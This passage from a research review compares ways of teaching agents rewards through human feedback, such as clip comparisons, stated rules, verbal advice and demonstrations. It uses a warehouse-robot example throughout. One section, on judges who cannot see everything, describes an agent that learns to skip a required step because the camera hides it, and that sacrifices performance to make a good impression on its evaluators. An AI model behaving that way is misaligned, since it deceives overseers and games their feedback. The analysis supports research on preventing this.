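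The learned reward can be poor even when people's answers fit the assumed model. On the delivery task, people trained to compare clips by partial return gave answers that matched that model well, yet the rewards learned from those answers often led to poor driving. Few of the clips ended early, so the answers again gave little information about the overall level of the reward. Adding 50 simulated comparisons with clips that did end early improved the results.

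### Disagreement

All these models assume that a person's preferences are stable, apart from some random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Even when they had first called one answer much better, they repeated that choice only 74 per cent of the time. A simple reading of the 2017 allowance is that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise have a firm preference, in which case they should repeat about 90 per cent of their choices.

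Different people can agree more often than that. In *TaP* (2025), pairs of annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 samples, above the more usual 60 to 75 per cent. The rates depend on the material and instructions, so they don't show that people agree with others more than with themselves.

Some judgements that look inconsistent are informative. In *RoboArena* (2025), people who compared real robots also scored how much of the task each had completed, and in 11 per cent of comparisons their preference didn't match the scores. In one comparison, both robots got full marks for taking an object out of a bowl, but the evaluator preferred the one that put it on the table next to the bowl. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that people rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different moments. The paper treats this as inconsistency, but some of it could come from people judging an agent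 against its earlier behaviour.

Disagreement about the goal is harder to handle. If one owner always prefers deliveries with the badge and another always prefers the faster shortcut, the pooled answers split evenly and the reward model scores both deliveries the same, so the robot learns neither owner's preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Writing down explicitly what each preference was about before labelling made it possible to avoid such conflicts.

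### When people can't see everything

The judges were consistent when they approved of a robot gripper that only seemed to hold its object, but the camera view misled them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that people form beliefs about what they can't see and then judge behaviour by the return they expect. Under this assumption, the standard method favours whatever looks best to the judges, even with unlimited comparisons.

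Suppose the warehouse camera shows the cold-room door but not the front desk. A delivery is worth 10 with the badge and −10 without it. If the owners believe that 90 per cent of robots at the door have the badge, they will value every entry at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The shortcut looks as good to them as the proper trip and takes less time, so the robot learns to skip the desk. If a robot stopped to hold its badge up to the camera, they would value its entry at 10, minus a penalty for stopping.

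Lang and colleagues prove that if such a policy is worse than the best one, it makes people overestimate it more than they would the best one, gives up some performance to make a good impression, or does both. A program that knows what people can see and what they believe can correct for some of this, but in other cases people's answers still fit several different rewards. If every entry looks identical to the owners, they can't teach the badge rule through comparisons until they get another source of information, such as the door log.

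### How the model changes the rule

Now suppose the owners can see everything, and the robot's state records whether it has the badge. Each step gives a reward of −0.1 and a proper delivery gives 10. The robot is at a junction without the badge, 60 steps from completing a proper delivery, so the highest total reward it can still get is 10 − 6 = 4. In one clip it drives ten steps towards the desk. In the other it drives ten steps towards the cold room, leaving it 70 steps from completing the delivery.

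Both clips have a partial return of −1. Their regrets are 4 − (−1 + 5) = 0 and 4 − (−1 + 3) = 2, so the regret model predicts that 88 per cent of answers will favour the desk clip. An owner who knows the rule would also choose that clip. If the learner assumes regret, it can explain the choice by a reward for entering the cold room with the badge. If it assumes partial return, it has to give the steps towards the desk a higher reward of their own, and the robot may keep returning there to collect it.

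The opposite mistake is possible too. If a robot cuts across the path of a forklift and nothing happens, someone who was told to judge immediate outcomes may prefer that clip because it is faster. A learner that assumes people judge clips by regret would take this preference as approval of the robot's decision to cut across.

The owners could avoid choosing a model by comparing whole deliveries that start from the same place. If the robot's actions have predictable results, partial return and regret agree on these comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs with its simulated teacher because the partial return of short clips doesn't match human judgements. But when the owners compare whole deliveries, the learner has to work out which of the many steps decided their answer.

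## Which kinds of teaching cost people least and help agents most

If the warehouse owners compare whole deliveries, they have to watch two complete trips for every answer. Short clips take far less time, and advocates of comparisons think comparing them is well worth the effort. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes comparisons as easy to collect, although each conveys little information, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes them as generally easier to give than ratings. Kambhampati and colleagues object that comparing clips is still far too much work when people could simply state what they want.

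People who favor comparisons and people who favor stated rules are partly counting different kinds of effort. The total effort depends on how long each answer takes, how many answers the agent needs, and how much one-time work goes into building a vocabulary or interface beforehand. Comparisons are quick and need little preparation, while stated rules let the agent learn from few answers.

### Comparing clips, filling in a form and talking

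Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, came close to testing the two sides against each other. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They then conveyed how fast it should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should notify them. Each person used three methods:

| Method | What people did | Average time |
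|---|---|---|
| Form | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Plain language | Watched the task in phases and commented freely | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | Chose between pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 min, with about 41 of 153 pairs done |

People took about 44 seconds per comparison, roughly ten times as long as the 2017 contractors. At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated talking as less demanding than comparing on every scale of the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Talking took two minutes longer than filling in the form, but people found it less mentally and physically demanding.

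A language model turned the spoken or typed comments into if–then rules, and most participants agreed that the resulting settings suited them. But the test put comparisons at a disadvantage, because the program asked about every possible pair instead of choosing informative ones. Nobody finished the comparisons, so Shankar and colleagues couldn't check whether they would have led to better behaviour.

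Better design can make comparisons less work for people. In a study of robot tabletop and navigation tasks, people rated their workload at a median of 1.83 when *CRED* (2026) generated the clips, and at 2.33 and 2.67 with two other methods. The display can also affect how well agents learn. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had experts teach for 21 minutes with ordinary pairs and for 21 minutes with a display that let them explore many clips and compare groups. The agents' average reward was 648 with pairs and 1,043 with groups, although the group display produced higher rewards in only seven of ten sessions.

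Comparisons also take much less physical effort than guiding a robot by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a physical demand of 3.8 for 12 people who answered comparison questions and 31.7 for 12 others who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. It found no evidence that comparisons required more mental effort. When the program explained its questions, people found the work even easier.

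### What people try to say with a reward button

A quick answer can still waste the teacher's effort if the agent misinterprets it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants used a mouse to send positive or negative messages, which they could attach to an object. The instructions described the messages as feedback and said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do.

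Many people tried to guide the agent's next action anyway. Fifteen of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. But the learning algorithm treated the praise as a reward for the current state of the whole kitchen. Many participants later stopped sending messages about objects because the messages didn't seem to work.

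In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so that it could accept guidance about future actions. A second group of people then taught it, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

In the first study, most people also gave more messages per action over at least the first three quarters of training. Some explained in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping. Trainers in other studies gave less feedback over time, so how much feedback a person will give probably depends on the agent's progress as well as on fatigue.

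*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared advice about the next action with praise and criticism of past ones. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 trained two agents by voice to rescue an injured person in a Minecraft-like game while avoiding radiation. One agent used policy shaping and learned from remarks such as "That's great." The other learned from the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Each word acted like a push, moving the agent in that direction for several steps before it went back to choosing its own actions. The agent also remembered the advice for each place, and the person could replace it at any time.

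People spent less time training the agent that took advice than the one that took praise and criticism, and the advice agent earned more reward. They also found it less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer about how it used their input. The number of remarks did not differ significantly between the agents, so each piece of advice seems to have helped more than each piece of praise or criticism.

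However, the experiment compared two whole algorithms. The advice agent followed advice immediately, while the other agent changed its behaviour less directly, which may explain some of the difference. When participants explained their frustration, they mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices and waiting for it to respond. They didn't mention training time or reward.

The game also suited advice because people could easily see which of four directions was best. The owners could tell the warehouse robot to go to the desk, but they couldn't specify the motor commands for carrying things smoothly.

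### Instructions, descriptions and demonstrations

"Go to the desk" helps with the present delivery, while "the cold room requires a badge" also helps with later ones. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call the first kind of remark an instruction and the second a description. They argue that the better choice depends on how long the agent will act alone. If it faces H situations, the average value of a remark is

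(1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × value later.

Suppose the instruction "go to the desk" is worth 1 today but 0.2 on a typical later delivery, when the robot may already have the badge, and the badge rule is worth 0.7 each time, because the robot must still work out what to do. The instruction is better for a single delivery, but its average value falls to 0.6 over two deliveries and 0.28 over ten, while the rule's stays at 0.7.

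The researchers tested this idea on 99 people who advised tourists about picking mushrooms. The advisers chose from menus of instructions, which named a mushroom to pick, and descriptions, which gave the value of a feature such as blue. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit more.

A program learned more from an adviser's remarks when it also considered why the adviser had chosen them. Its expected reward in future patches was 0.94, compared with 0.79 when it took each remark literally. Both readings also gave an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a head start. Over 25 choices, the agent fell short of the best possible total by 12.1 points without advice, 10.2 with the literal reading, and 9.6 with the reading that considered the adviser's reasons.

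This experiment didn't test rules about order, because each choice was independent of the others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that instructions may be better when preferences depend on history, as the badge rule does.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared language with demonstration, using people as both teachers and learners. The teacher could see which coloured shapes earned a point and which lost one, while the learner had to collect shapes without knowing their values. Some teachers typed messages, and others showed the learner how they would play. The simplest scoring rules depended on one feature, such as colour, while a harder one might favour filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones.

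In the first experiment, with 416 people, learners acquired the rules more accurately from language than from demonstrations, and the difference grew as the rules became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. With the harder rules in a second experiment, demonstrators found the game easy but their learners found it hard. When teachers used language and could see the shapes' features, both teachers and learners found the game easy.

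That advantage depended on a shared vocabulary. In the second experiment, with 568 people, some teachers could not see the objects' colours, shapes and fillings, only where the good and bad objects were. Teaching through language became much less effective, while demonstrations worked about as well as before.

People may also leave out part of what they know. In an earlier study with nearly the same title, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who used language named the most valuable objects immediately. They mentioned other useful facts, such as that triangles were worthless, only later or not at all.

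### A remark instead of a second clip

People can also comment on one clip instead of choosing between two. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a clip and makes a remark such as "move farther from the stove". The system turns the clip and the remark into vectors and adds them. The sum represents an imaginary clip that follows the advice, and the Bradley–Terry model learns to score it above the real one.

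The program also learns from the person's choice of remark. Someone who mentions the stove probably cares more about it than about speed, so the imaginary clip should also score higher than clips that follow other remarks the person could have made. In tests with a real robot, people rated this method 23.9 per cent higher on average than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient.

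The time saved is modest, and the researchers first had to collect more than 300 recorded runs and more than 600 sentences for each of two simulated tasks to teach the system what remarks mean. The system then matched new remarks to the right kind of change about 83 to 85 per cent of the time.

Studies can easily leave preparation time out of their comparisons. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tests a tool for choosing reward functions and acknowledges that its timings exclude the work of putting preferences in order, which the tool requires.

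### Six types of feedback from a simulated teacher

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers more kinds of teaching than any of these studies, but a program did all the teaching. It produced six types of feedback for ten simulated tasks, which included walking robots, a robot arm and driving:

| Type | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
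| Comparison | The clip with the higher return |
| Demonstration | A run by an expert agent |
| Correction | An expert's better version of a clip |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar steps |
| Descriptive preference | The group of steps with the higher average reward |

When feedback was accurate, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, with exceptions such as a swimming robot that learned most from demonstrations. Some types of feedback matched the expert agent on three tasks, but on others, including Ant, the results were much worse than with the true reward.

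When the researchers added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Moderate errors sometimes improved agents taught by corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences.

Combining all six types did not reliably help. Averaging their rewards matched the best single type on Half-Cheetah, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type. Giving less weight to uncertain predictions didn't solve the problem.

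These results challenge the assumption that comparisons are the best feedback, but they don't show that people should write descriptions instead, because a person can't state the exact average reward of a group of similar steps. Also, unlike the rule about the badge, each description applied to single steps without their history.

The experiment also treated 10,000 items of each type as equivalent. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours, and 10,000 demonstrations would probably take far longer. Ranking the types by how much they help the agent per hour of human work could therefore give quite different results.

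Simulated teachers can't show how much effort teaching takes people, because they never get tired or frustrated, and researchers decide in advance how often they make mistakes. They also don't choose what is worth saying. In one of Krening and Feigh's simulations, a program gave advice at random moments, 20 per cent of the time. An agent that followed each piece of advice for five steps kept running into walls, and eventually did worse than one that followed it for a single step. A person would have noticed this and corrected the agent. Given only two well-chosen words, "down" and "right", the five-step agent completed the task by the shortest route every time.

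People may also disagree with a simulated teacher about what is good. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared pairs of clips and could see each clip's true return. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-return clip looked clumsy or indirect.

### When a vocabulary pays for itself

Preparation may be worthwhile if people use it often enough. Suppose the warehouse owners can teach rules either through comparisons or by stating them, and both methods work. Teaching a rule through comparisons takes 700 of them, as many as the 2017 robot tasks used, or about 47 minutes at four seconds each. Stating, testing and rewording a rule takes 5 minutes, but an engineer must first spend 40 hours building the vocabulary and detectors. Suppose also that setting up the comparisons takes no time and that an hour of the engineer's time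 counts the same as an hour of the owners'.

The number of rules needed to break even is

set-up time / (time to teach a rule by comparisons − time to state it).

Stating a rule saves about 42 minutes, so the owners recover the 2,400 minutes of set-up with the 58th rule. The result changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Rules needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
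| Each comparison takes 44 seconds | 5 |
| Set-up takes one hour | 2 |
| Each rule takes only 100 comparisons | 1,440 |

One hour of set-up might be realistic if an existing model recognises badges and doors. Otherwise, a warehouse with three rules might do better with comparisons, if comparisons can convey the rules at all.

The owners might need to give as few as 17 answers, but only if the robot already shares their vocabulary, and setting that up would take them extra work.

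Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) note in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* that the features engineers design to describe a robot's behaviour may leave out what users care about, and that labelling behaviour to teach features is tedious. They instead learn features from what people do anyway. Twenty-five people browsed videos, sounds and head movements to design signals for a small robot. The program treated the options a person tried as similar to each other and different from those the person ignored.

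The resulting features helped the robot learn the preferences of 42 other people with fewer interactions than features learned without human input. This spreads the set-up effort over many users and makes comparisons less work too. But the features are unnamed numbers, so people couldn't use them to state a rule.

### Tacit and explicit tasks

The case for comparisons is stronger when a task is hard to put into words, like the smooth carry, as the 2017 backflip suggests. Results from Yang, Jun and colleagues suggest that remarks such as "more smoothly" could work even better once a system has learned what the words mean. Sumers, Ho and colleagues limit their conclusions to rules about features. They point out that teachers of music, dance and sport still rely heavily on demonstration, despite having large technical vocabularies.

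The evidence about effort favours stating the badge rule. Shankar and colleagues found that people could convey their preferences in minutes with a form or in plain language, while half an hour of comparisons wasn't enough to finish. It is therefore plausible that comparing clips is too burdensome for explicit tasks. However, no study appears to have had some people teach an agent an explicit rule by comparing clips and others teach the same rule by stating it, then measured both total effort and the agent's behaviour. Without such a study, it is unclear how much effort stating a rule saves when the agent follows it equally well.
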